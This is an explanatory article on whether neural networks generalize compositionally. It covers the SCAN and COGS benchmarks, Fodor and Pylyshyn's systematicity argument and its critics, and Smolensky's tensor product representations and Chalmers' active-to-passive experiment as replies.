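# Systematic compositional generalization in neural networks

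## What does it mean to generalize compositionally?

Systematic compositional generalization is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts by applying rules already learned. For example, a person who knows "walk" and "walk twice" and has just learned the verb "jump" will jump two times when told to "jump twice", even if they have never heard that phrase. Researchers have been actively testing whether artificial neural networks do the same since *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a miniature command language built for this purpose. The dispute behind these experiments dates to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain this ability.

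The debate uses a few terms from philosophy and linguistics. Compositionality is a property of a language. In a compositional language, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its parts and how they combine. For example, "jump twice" gets its meaning from "jump", "twice" and the rule for attaching a modifier to a verb. Systematicity is a property of whoever uses the language. It means that abilities with related structures occur together, so anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Productivity is the capacity to handle an unbounded number of new structures, including ones longer or deeper than any encountered before. An example is the series "it's raining", "she knows that it's raining", "he believes that she knows that it's raining", which can continue indefinitely.

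It is unclear how far human systematicity extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compositionality* (2004) asks, for example, whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". The principle of compositionality has a worse problem because, on its own, it excludes almost nothing. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that a scheme that treats every sentence as one unanalysed part with its own meaning does not formally violate the principle. A researcher therefore has to specify the parts and rules at issue before testing anything. Hupkes and colleagues add that any model that answers correctly outside its training data must have recombined something. Its parts and rules may still differ from the ones that people take to underlie the language.

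Compositional generalization, the thing the experiments measure, is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that the learner met in other combinations or alone.

### Lexical, structural and length generalization

A command can be new in more than one way. In the table, brackets only mark which words belong together.

| Kind of generalization | Training includes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "walk", "walk twice", "jump" | "jump twice" |
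| Structural | "walk twice", "jump twice", "walk and jump" | "(walk and jump) twice" |
| Length | "(walk twice) and (jump twice)", "(walk four times) and jump", "walk and (jump four times)" | "(walk four times) and (jump four times)" |

In the lexical case, the structure is familiar, but one word has not appeared in it before. In the structural case, every word is familiar, but "twice" has never applied to a whole phrase. In the length case, the words and structure are both familiar, but the answer is eight actions long, and no answer in training had more than five.

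Kim and Linzen (2020) draw the same line between lexical and structural generalization in *COGS*, a benchmark that pairs English sentences with formal statements of their meaning. To test lexical generalization, they use "hedgehog" only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and then as an object in a test sentence ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). To test structural generalization, they attach phrases like "on the plate" only to objects in training and then test "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses the lexical kind as "smart template filling". This is partly right, since a learner with the template "___ twice" only needs to put "jump" in the slot.

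In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed a different scale, which *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) recommends for judging benchmarks. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations only if each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position. A quasi-systematic learner can also handle embedded clauses, under a similar condition. A strongly systematic learner can use words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses. Whether a test counts as hard therefore depends on the classification. The hedgehog sentence requires strong systematicity on Hadley's scale, but Kim and Linzen classify it as lexical generalization, the kind their networks did better on.

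Length generalization is often grouped with other kinds of compositional generalization, but *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) formally separates the two. In its definitions, a model trained on sequences up to some length T achieves length generalization if it makes no errors at any length, and compositional generalization if it makes no errors on a different mix of sequences no longer than T. No finite experiment can confirm success at every length, so benchmarks test only a sample of lengths or depths. COGS, for example, trains on phrases nested up to two deep and tests depths of three to twelve. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) nonetheless defines structural generalization without any bound, requiring the model to be right on any new configuration.

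People do not meet that demand in practice. They lose track of deeply embedded sentences, which is usually attributed to limited memory rather than a lack of the underlying ability. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, suggest that the same explanation may apply to some of the failures of networks. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, go further and argue that systematic generalization does not require productivity, since a learner can recombine parts systematically within the lengths it has practised. That seems right, so failure on long sequences alone does not show that a network cannot recombine parts.

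### Networks, training and prompting

A neural network is a large collection of simple numerical units joined by links, and each link has a number called a weight. A unit's activity depends on the sum of the activities of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the outputs.

Training uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as "walk twice" and WALK WALK. The network produces an output, the training program measures how far it is from the correct one, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Lake and Baroni repeated this cycle 100,000 times per network. Nobody writes a rule for "twice" into the system. If the network ends up with something like a rule, that is because weights that behave that way reduced the error.

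Commands and action sequences vary in length, so the usual choice is a sequence-to-sequence model. An encoder turns the input words into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses these and its own earlier output to generate one symbol at a time until it produces a stop symbol. In the 2018 experiments, both the encoder and the decoder were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it.

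The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaces the running summary with attention. Each position in the sequence draws information directly from other positions, in proportions that depend on their contents. The position holding "twice" can therefore draw on whatever verb comes before it. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to looking up an address in memory, an operation central to symbolic computing.

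A large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Users steer it with a prompt, which is the text it continues. The prompt may contain worked examples, such as a few invented words with their meanings, followed by a new combination to interpret. Learning a task from such examples, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The model may also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model does not have to produce the whole answer at once.

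A model can learn through its weights or from its prompt, and testing whether it can carry out "jump twice" measures something different in each case. A network trained from scratch on SCAN has only the training pairs to learn from. A language model given an invented word for "jump" in its prompt has already been trained on a large part of the written record, which includes many examples of actions done twice.

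### Why the split decides what a test measures

Machine learning researchers usually split a dataset into training and test examples at random, which makes the test set in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same statistical source as the training data. A random split is a weak test of composition because a network could store fragments of the training commands with their outputs and join them, a strategy that Lake and Baroni call "mix-and-match". For example, their random test set included the command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The full command is not in the training set, but "jump opposite right after" and "walk around right thrice" both occur there 83 times. Reducing the training set to only 2% of the commands did not remove the problem, because every test command without a conjunction still occurred in training, eight times on average.

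A systematic split closes that route. The experimenter leaves "jump" in the training set on its own and moves every longer command containing it to the test set. Now there is no fragment to retrieve, because nothing in training pairs "jump twice", or anything like it, with JUMP JUMP. The network has to have learned something general from the other verbs. Lake and Baroni write the rule as

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*),

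where *x* can be any verb. The test set is out-of-distribution in its surface statistics, since "jump" suddenly appears in company it never kept before. Described in terms of rules, they argue, training and test look much the same.

A fair objection is that the training data never establish that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". A learner that treated "jump" as an exception, usable only on its own, would fit every training example equally well. Lake and Baroni partly concede this. They say the setup may be too opaque for a model with no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and they ran further tests that supplied some. So a systematic split measures which of several generalizations consistent with the data a learner prefers. People bring a strong preference to the task, and the question is whether networks have it or can acquire it.

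Performance on the two kinds of test still differs in recent work. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers, each on 30 million puzzles, to turn one six-by-six grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test set, but 55.3% of puzzles built so that the moves cancel or conceal one another's effects. The gap remained for puzzles no longer than those in training, so length cannot fully explain it. These models are small by current standards (the largest has 88 million parameters), and the result is not direct evidence about frontier systems.

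Even a careful split can mislead, because a new combination may do the same thing as one in the training set. "Jump and jump", for example, produces the same actions as "jump twice". Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this composition equivalence, meaning that two different sequences of operations compute the same overall function. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network can pass by reusing a function it has already learned. They argue that a test combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new. They also track module coverage, which is how fully the training set covers each operation in the positions and pairings that the test uses. Outsiders cannot run either check on commercial language models because they do not know exactly what the training text contained.

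Most of these benchmarks report exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output is correct. If the correct response to "jump thrice" is JUMP JUMP JUMP, then JUMP JUMP scores zero, just as WALK does. A network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get a 50-symbol answer entirely right only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). A low score on long items may therefore reflect either a missing rule or a small, steady error rate, and distinguishing the two requires inspecting the errors.

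People do not score 100% either. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave 25 people a small invented language to learn from 14 examples, and 80.7% of their answers exactly matched the rule-based output. Scoring by exact match also assumes that there is only one right answer. Qi and colleagues could not assume this because many sequences of moves can produce the same grid, so they ran each proposed solution and checked the result.

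### What recombination saves

Suppose a language has 100 verbs and 100 modifiers, and any verb can take any modifier. A learner who memorizes the meaning of each two-word command needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, while one who composes meanings needs only 200 words and one rule. Each new verb gives the first learner 100 more commands to memorize but the second only one more word. With a third slot of 100 options, the first learner needs 1,000,000 entries and the second needs 300 words and a rule or two. Vegner and colleagues make the general point that a systematic learner's need for data should grow linearly with the number of concepts, and an unsystematic learner's exponentially, provided that the grammar lets the concepts combine freely.

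Real networks are not lookup tables, and the amount of data they need falls somewhere between these extremes. Still, the contrast gives a reason to care about "jump twice" beyond the philosophy of mind. By the estimates that Griffiths and colleagues cite, a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. In 2018 Lake and Baroni suspected that networks need so much data partly because they lack systematicity. That is plausible, but people also start out with other advantages, such as early biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes, and we can't tell from the gap in word counts how much is due to these and how much to skill at recombination.

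### Three separate questions

Arguments about composition in networks tend to conflate three questions. One is whether networks behave systematically, which splits and scores like those just described can answer, within their limits.

Explaining why a network behaves systematically requires looking at its internal workings. Vegner and colleagues stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about mental representations, whereas most benchmarks record only behaviour. A network can get the right answers by a shortcut that will fail on another dataset, or contain well-structured representations and fail to use them. The distinction also matters to philosophers, because if language models handle new sentences without processing them compositionally, then the human ability to handle new sentences is weaker evidence that human languages are compositional.

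It is also unclear whether general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, needs this ability. A system that recombines poorly might compensate by training on much more data, roughly as in the calculation above, or by writing out its reasoning step by step. But the combinations that matter most in new work might be too rare for any amount of data to cover. A score on "jump twice" cannot by itself show whether compositional failure would prevent general AI or only increase the data or computation it needs.

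## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn argue against neural networks?

Fodor and Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* in 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular among psychologists. They argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks, and defended the classical view that thinking is computation over structured symbols. Many connectionists hoped to replace that view.

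Both sides accepted that minds contain representations (states that stand for things in the world) and that a physical network could underlie them. They disagreed about what structure the representations have. In outline, the argument is:

1. Mental abilities are systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind's architecture has to explain why this is so. It is not enough for the theory to allow it.
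3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, and mental processes respond to the arrangement of those parts, then systematicity is what one would expect.
4. In connectionist theories, representations have no such parts, so a mind with only one of the two abilities is as possible as a mind with both.
5. No other known mechanism would make minds systematic.
6. Therefore the mind has a classical architecture, and a network can at most be the machinery it runs on.

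The conclusion does not follow logically, because it depends on the classical view being the best explanation available. The fifth step describes the state of research in 1988, so a good explanation of systematicity in terms of networks would defeat the argument even if every other step were true. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, rejects the inference as invalid but grants that connectionists face an important challenge.

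### Symbols that contain their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it also writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", and the machine picks out that part. The same rule applies to "C and D" and to "(A or B) and (C or D)", where each part has parts of its own.

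In the connectionist machine, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. This machine also correctly infers "A" from "A and B". But only the label of the "A and B" unit has a part that means "A", not the unit itself, and swapping the labels would not change how the machine runs. To infer "C" from "C and D", the machine needs two more units and another link.

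Many networks spread each representation over a large number of units. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this does not give the representation constituents, because a constituent must have its own meaning and the individual units need not have one. If the units do have meanings, such as "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object", then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so the network represents both thoughts the same way.

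Units for more specific roles, such as "subject who loves Mary", would separate them. But a network would then need roughly as many units as English has sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed 20-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Giving the features parts of their own would avoid the need for so many units, but it would also bring back classical symbols. Paul Smolensky tried to find another solution with tensor product representations, which tie each word to its role within a vector.

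### Four features of thought

The oldest argument for structured representations is the argument from productivity. People have finite brains but seem able to understand an unbounded number of sentences, which suggests that they reuse a finite stock of parts and rules. Lengthening the tape of a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes on a tape) adds memory without changing the program. A neural network's memory is in its units and connections, so adding memory produces a different network.

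Connectionists could respond by denying that human ability is unbounded. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also nests clauses and is easy to follow. They still chose not to rely on productivity, because systematicity supports the same conclusion with a weaker assumption.

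Systematicity concerns only short, ordinary sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast a native speaker with someone who has memorized part of a phrase book, who might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, yet have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn call minds with isolated abilities "punctate" and claim that there are none. They extend this claim to animals, betting that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square, but they cite no animal experiments for this.

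Fodor and Pylyshyn use compositionality to explain why the abilities that go together also have related meanings. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, but need not be able to think that 2 + 2 = 4. The first two thoughts are related because "John", "loves" and "the girl" contribute roughly the same meaning to both sentences. Idioms fit this account, since the usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" do not help anyone understand "kicked the bucket". Reasoning also depends on stable meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

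Fodor and Pylyshyn's last argument concerns the coherence of inference. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". A classical system uses the same operation for both inferences, but a network with a separate unit for each premise could just as easily make only one of them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge that most of this is one argument. They argue that connectionism treats mental representations as a list, and that "any collection of items is a possible list".

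### Why a lookup table explains nothing

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) clarify what the 1988 argument requires by using a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are people and R means "loves". A lookup table with four rows can handle this language, each row pairing a whole sentence with its meaning. The table makes no mistakes and is probably the most efficient solution for such a small language.

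If every speaker of this language understands all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why. Its rows are independent, so deleting the one for bRa leaves a table that still works for the other three. Any selection of rows is possible, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible repertoires, and only one includes all four sentences.

A system with the parts a, b and R and the single rule "name, R, name" allows far fewer repertoires. With all of these, it has all four sentences. Without b it has only aRa, without a it has only bRb, and without R or the rule it has none. Losing one part never leaves it with three. The difference grows quickly with the size of the language. Ten names make 100 sentences, for which a table allows about 10³⁰ repertoires and the rule allows 1,024. If all the minds we meet have complete repertoires, the rule explains why, whereas with a table it would be a coincidence.

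So the argument is about explanation and does not imply that networks cannot behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network can realize virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. An engineer could include a unit for bRa in every network that has one for aRb. But Fodor and Brian McLaughlin pointed out in 1990 that the engineer could equally well tie aRb to an unrelated thought, zSq (recounted in Aizawa, 2020, *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*). Connectionism permits both arrangements, so it does not explain why minds have the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that would make nature produce only systematic minds.

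A network that gets every "jump twice" command right does not by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because its success might be an accident of that network or its training data. An answer would have to explain why networks of that design, with that kind of training, reliably become systematic. Failures are easier to interpret, since they are actual cases of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said the architecture allows.

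### The implementation dilemma

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) states the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If it cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by building a classical system out of network units, it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to neural networks as implementations of symbolic systems. They compared such networks to the hardware of a VAX, a common computer of the time. Physically, a VAX is a network of elements that pass electrical activity to one another, but an explanation of how it processes data has to mention symbols and the operations on them. Similarly, people who model molecules do not claim to have a new theory of geology that does away with rocks and rivers. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed that networks might carry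 out some mental processes without symbols, most likely statistical inference, but they doubted that much of thinking works this way.

The second horn of the dilemma would disappoint a psychologist who hoped to do without symbols, but an engineer would be happy with a network that had learned to implement them.

It is also debatable whether these are the only two options. Antony objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn beg the question in arguing that the classical and connectionist views are incompatible. They certainly risk this, because if every network with structured representations counts as classical by definition, no network could be a rival explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn do offer a stricter test, under which the parts of a symbol must correspond to real physical structures that cause the system's behaviour. But this leaves room for a network that uses information about structure carried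 by its states, even though those states don't literally contain the parts.

### Can a classical system be unsystematic?

The calculation for the four-sentence language assumed a single rule. A symbolic system could instead have two rules, "a, R, any name" and "any name, R, b". It could then produce exactly three of the four sentences, aRa, aRb and bRb, but not bRa, even though its symbols have parts and its rules act on them. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, give a similar example of a grammar that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, even though it can put either person in either role. They credit the general objection to earlier work by Aizawa.

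So classical structure alone does not guarantee systematicity. A classicist must also assume that minds have the one rule rather than the pair. Phillips and Wilson consider this assumption ad hoc if its only support is the fact it is supposed to explain. They compare it to epicycles, the circles that Earth-centred astronomy added to the paths of the planets to match observations. The follow-up paper, *Categorial Compositionality II* (Phillips and Wilson, 2011), adds that the classical view does not require processes to fit the representations they act on. For example, if some representations put the relation before the names and others put it after them, a process designed for one format will fail on the other.

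Classicists answer that unsystematic systems are possible but contrived. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to explain an unsystematic mind. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly argue that rules restricting which names can go where make a system strictly more complex and need their own justification, whereas systematicity comes by default.

This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever produces minds, whether evolution or learning, favors simple rules, and that assumption is not part of the classical architecture. Connectionists could make a similar assumption if training tends to find weights that treat all names alike. Whether training does this is an empirical question that the 1988 argument cannot settle.

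Phillips and Wilson try to remove the need for extra assumptions by using category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. Their basic tool is the product. The product of a set of lovers and a set of beloveds is a collection P with two maps, which pick out the lover and the beloved in each item. For any collection Z with its own maps to lovers and beloveds, there must also be exactly one map from Z to P that agrees with those maps.

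Only the full set of four combinations, with one copy of each, meets this condition. Suppose Z has a single item, with b as the lover and a as the beloved. If P contains only aRa, aRb and bRb, there is nothing in P to map this item to, so P is not a product. If P contains two copies of bRa, the item could map to either one, so P is still not a product. Phillips and Wilson derive the product from a more general construction called an adjunction, which guarantees that the product exists and is essentially unique.

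This condition identifies the systematic repertoire precisely and excludes the three-sentence grammar. But it leaves open why brains should realize products and not some other construction. A table with all four rows also meets the condition, so the mathematics alone does not explain how a mind comes to satisfy it. Phillips and Wilson (2016), in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, acknowledge that cognitive scientists still have no agreed explanation.

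### How systematic are people?

Other critics reject the premise that people are systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that even language is not systematic. Johnson defines a language as systematic if words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence without making it ungrammatical. English often fails this test. One can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

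A defender could put "show" and "describe" in different categories, but if we create a new category whenever two words behave differently, every language is systematic by definition and there is nothing left to explain. By that standard, a network that accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John" could count as having learned a fully systematic language with unusual word categories. Johnson adds that real grammatical categories overlap. "Boil" and "cook" share one pattern ("the meat boiled", "the meat cooked"), while "eat" and "cook" share another ("Mary ate", "Mary cooked").

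These examples weaken claims about grammar more than claims about understanding. "Alice described Martha the book" is bad English, but anyone who knows the words can tell what it means. Johnson deliberately tests for grammaticality, while Fodor and Pylyshyn were mainly concerned with what people can understand and think. The point about categories is harder to answer, because it requires anyone who claims systematicity to first specify which abilities count as related. This can be done for a limited claim, such as one about swapping the two people in "John loves Mary".

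The case that thought is systematic is less direct than the case for language. According to Johnson, it rests only on the analogy with language and on intuition, and intuition is unreliable here. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not the large sphere inside the small box, contrary to the seemingly obvious principle that anyone who can imagine two objects can also imagine them with their positions swapped. Aizawa reports that other critics have called the systematicity of thought a myth because Fodor cited no scientific literature to establish it.

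Aizawa replies that the evidence comes from the linguistics of the 1960s, which Fodor knew well. Children hear a limited sample of sentences and then understand many new ones. A child who knows sentences about John and Mary loving each other, and then learns "likes" from "John likes Mary", can also understand "Mary likes John". Fodor argued in 1987 that "just a little systematicity" would be enough, since the rival theories are compatible with thought not being systematic at all. So Aizawa suggests that the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. McLaughlin goes further and maintains that thought clearly is systematic once we define the notion properly.

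Some philosophers accept that thought is systematic but hold that it gets this from language. Aizawa doubts that language could fully explain it. If sentences had reusable parts and thoughts did not, people should be able to work out the grammar of "Mary loves John" and still be unable to think the thought it expresses. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, nonetheless warns against inferring too quickly from systematicity that thought has a language-like format.

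Fodor's weaker premise is much easier to defend than the claim that minds are never punctate, and it is enough to pose the challenge. But if people are only partly systematic, classicists have to explain the exceptions as well as the pattern, and a single rule that applies equally to every name and every relation does not predict any exceptions.

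## How did defenders of neural networks reply?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network could distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" only by using an impossible number of units or by bringing back classical symbols. Paul Smolensky looked for an alternative to both. His 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, sets out the tensor product representation, a vector code for structures such as sentences and trees. He wanted networks to have the power that symbolic systems get from structure, but he expected a network that merely implemented such a system to be just as brittle.

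### Binding words to roles

The simplest code for a sentence is the sum of its word vectors, but this sum is the same whatever order the words are in. If cats is (1, 2), chase is (0, 1) and dogs is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (4, 4), and "dogs chase cats" is also (4, 4). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use the same two sentences to introduce the problem in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, then present evidence that trained networks develop codes of the kind Smolensky proposed.

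Smolensky's method treats a structure as a set of fillers, each with a role. In "cats chase dogs", cats fills the role of subject and dogs the role of object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind them, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result is the tensor product f ⊗ r, a grid with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. Adding the grids gives the code for the whole structure:

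structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose the subject role is (2, 1) and the object role is (1, 1). The table leaves out the verb because it contributes the same grid to both sentences. Each grid appears as its two rows.

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject binding | (2, 1), (4, 2) | (6, 3), (2, 1) |
| Object binding | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
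| Sum | (5, 4), (5, 3) | (7, 4), (4, 3) |

The sums now differ, although the same words went into both.

The network also has to be able to get the words back out. To find the subject, it needs an unbinding vector u whose dot product (multiply matching numbers, then add) is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here u is (1, −1). Applied to the two rows of the first sum, it gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is (1, 2), or cats. Applied to the second, it gives 7 − 4 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is dogs. In general,

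(Σ fⱼ ⊗ rⱼ) · uᵢ = Σ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

because the unbinding vector multiplies every filler except the right one by zero. Smolensky proves that this recovers each filler exactly if no role has two fillers and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so putting the verb back in would take role vectors of at least three.

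A network can use the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector, but other fillers then mix into the answer unless the roles are orthogonal (their dot products are zero). Smolensky calls this intrusion. The weight of a wrong filler relative to the right one is (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ). In the example this is 3/5, so asking for the subject of "cats chase dogs" returns five parts cats to three parts dogs.

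The method also has to handle Fodor and Pylyshyn's harder case, in which two sentences are in mind at once. Smolensky notes that if the only roles are "first" and "second", adding the codes for the letter pairs ab and cd gives the same total as adding those for ad and cb. Defining a letter's role by its neighbour removes this confusion. For sentences, a role can itself be a product of roles, such as "subject" within "first clause". But deeper nesting needs many more units. If fillers and roles each have 10 numbers, a simple binding takes 100 units and a binding one level deeper takes 1,000. A network of fixed size can still hold structures too big for it to represent exactly, with errors that grow gradually.

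Another awkward consequence is that, with orthogonal roles, the codes for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object have a dot product of zero. By that measure, they are no more alike than the codes for two unrelated words in those roles, although unbinding still recovers the same "cats" from both. In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) reject binding by multiplication altogether, arguing that a brain relying on it could not achieve the compositionality of human thought.

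### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, deny that Smolensky's codes escape the dilemma. They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" has written "cats", but no row or column of the grid (5, 4), (5, 3) is the vector for cats or for dogs. They argue that such a grid may represent a structure but does not have one, and that mental processes could not respond to the absent parts because absent parts cannot cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, still complained that Smolensky's account, in which the structure explains "acausally", sounded like "the offer of a free lunch".

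The objection has some force. Binding the fillers (5, 5) and (4, 3) to the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) produces the same grid, so the numbers alone do not determine what the parts are. But a network also has weighted connections. A unit connected to the top row with weights of 1 and −1 computes the first number of the subject, and its activity changes when the subject changes. Through those weights, the grid's effects depend on which word is the subject, even though the grid contains no copy of that word.

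Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that unbinding produces an explicit copy of "cats", and that whatever happens next is ordinary symbol processing. This answer works if every useful operation has to start with unbinding. Aydede points out in *Language of Thought* that they offer little support for this beyond asking how else a process could respond to structure. Aydede also doubts that the issue matters so much. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical architecture by its structured representations and by processes that respond to that structure, and a network might satisfy both conditions without writing the parts out. Aydede would then count it as having a new and interesting kind of language of thought. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher on the connectionist side, held instead that the difference between these two ways of implementing structure is precisely what separates classicists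 from connectionists. This part of the disagreement is largely about what to call such a network, while whether one can exist is a question for experiment.

### Rearranging a sentence without unpacking it

In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers ran an experiment with two neural networks, described in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). The first network, of a type designed by Jordan Pollack, learned to compress three words into one code. Each word was represented by 13 numbers. The network took three words, or 39 numbers, passed them through a middle layer of only 13 units, and was trained to reproduce all 39 as output. Once it could do this, the 13 numbers in the middle layer could stand for the three words together. This code was the same size as a word, so it could be fed back in as an input, which let the network encode phrases within phrases.

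With five choices for each subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". The first network learned to encode and decode all 250. The second network learned to turn the 13-number code for an active sentence into the code for the matching passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the first network to decode its outputs. All 50 were correct, and so were the results for turning passive sentences into active ones.

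Chalmers did not build in a step where the second network decoded the sentence, moved the words and encoded it again. A list of memorized pairs would have done no better than chance on the 50 new sentences. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present. It is slightly less conclusive evidence that the second network did nothing like extracting the words, because its middle layer might have partly separated them.

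The experiment is much weaker evidence of human-like systematicity. The first network had already trained on every test sentence, so only the step from active to passive was new. The second trained on a random 60% of the possible sentences, which almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers acknowledges that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, and he presents the result as proof that such a network can exist, not as a model of how anyone learns.

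Chalmers also objects to the form of the 1988 argument. It generalizes from networks with one unit per concept to all networks, including those that implement a classical machine. It would therefore prove that even those networks cannot have a compositional semantics, which nobody believes. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life is impossible on any planet and then, when reminded of the Earth, announces that life is impossible anywhere else. A defender of the argument could restate the premise as "no system without classical constituents can be compositional", which exempts classical machines but assumes most of what the argument was supposed to show.

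### Systematic by law or by luck

Fodor and McLaughlin held that it is a law of nature that minds are systematic, so a mind that can represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also represent bRa. They pointed out that an engineer could just as easily build a network in which the ability to represent aRb comes with the ability to represent something unrelated, such as zSq. No single working network can answer this point, because it would show only that a network can be systematic, not why minds must be.

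Chalmers replies that these are the wrong alternatives to consider. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He asks instead whether the same system would still have become systematic if it had developed in different conditions. A complete connectionist explanation therefore has to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and explain how networks reliably acquire that property as they develop. Chalmers thought that connectionists had done the first but not the second. That was a fair assessment, and it makes the philosophical demand testable, since researchers can train many networks from different starting weights and on different data.

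Classicists were not persuaded. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

In *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994) apply the same strict standard to the classical side. If mental processes respond only to the form of a thought, then anyone who can make an inference with one content should be able to make it with any other. Their test case is modus tollens: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. In a 1983 study of psychologists, biologists and physicists, 41% of those shown the inference with abstract letters recognized it as valid, compared with 69% of those shown a version about whether a dog called Rex was a terrier. Van Gelder and Niklasson warn against relying too heavily on these figures, but many other experiments have found that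 content affects reasoning.

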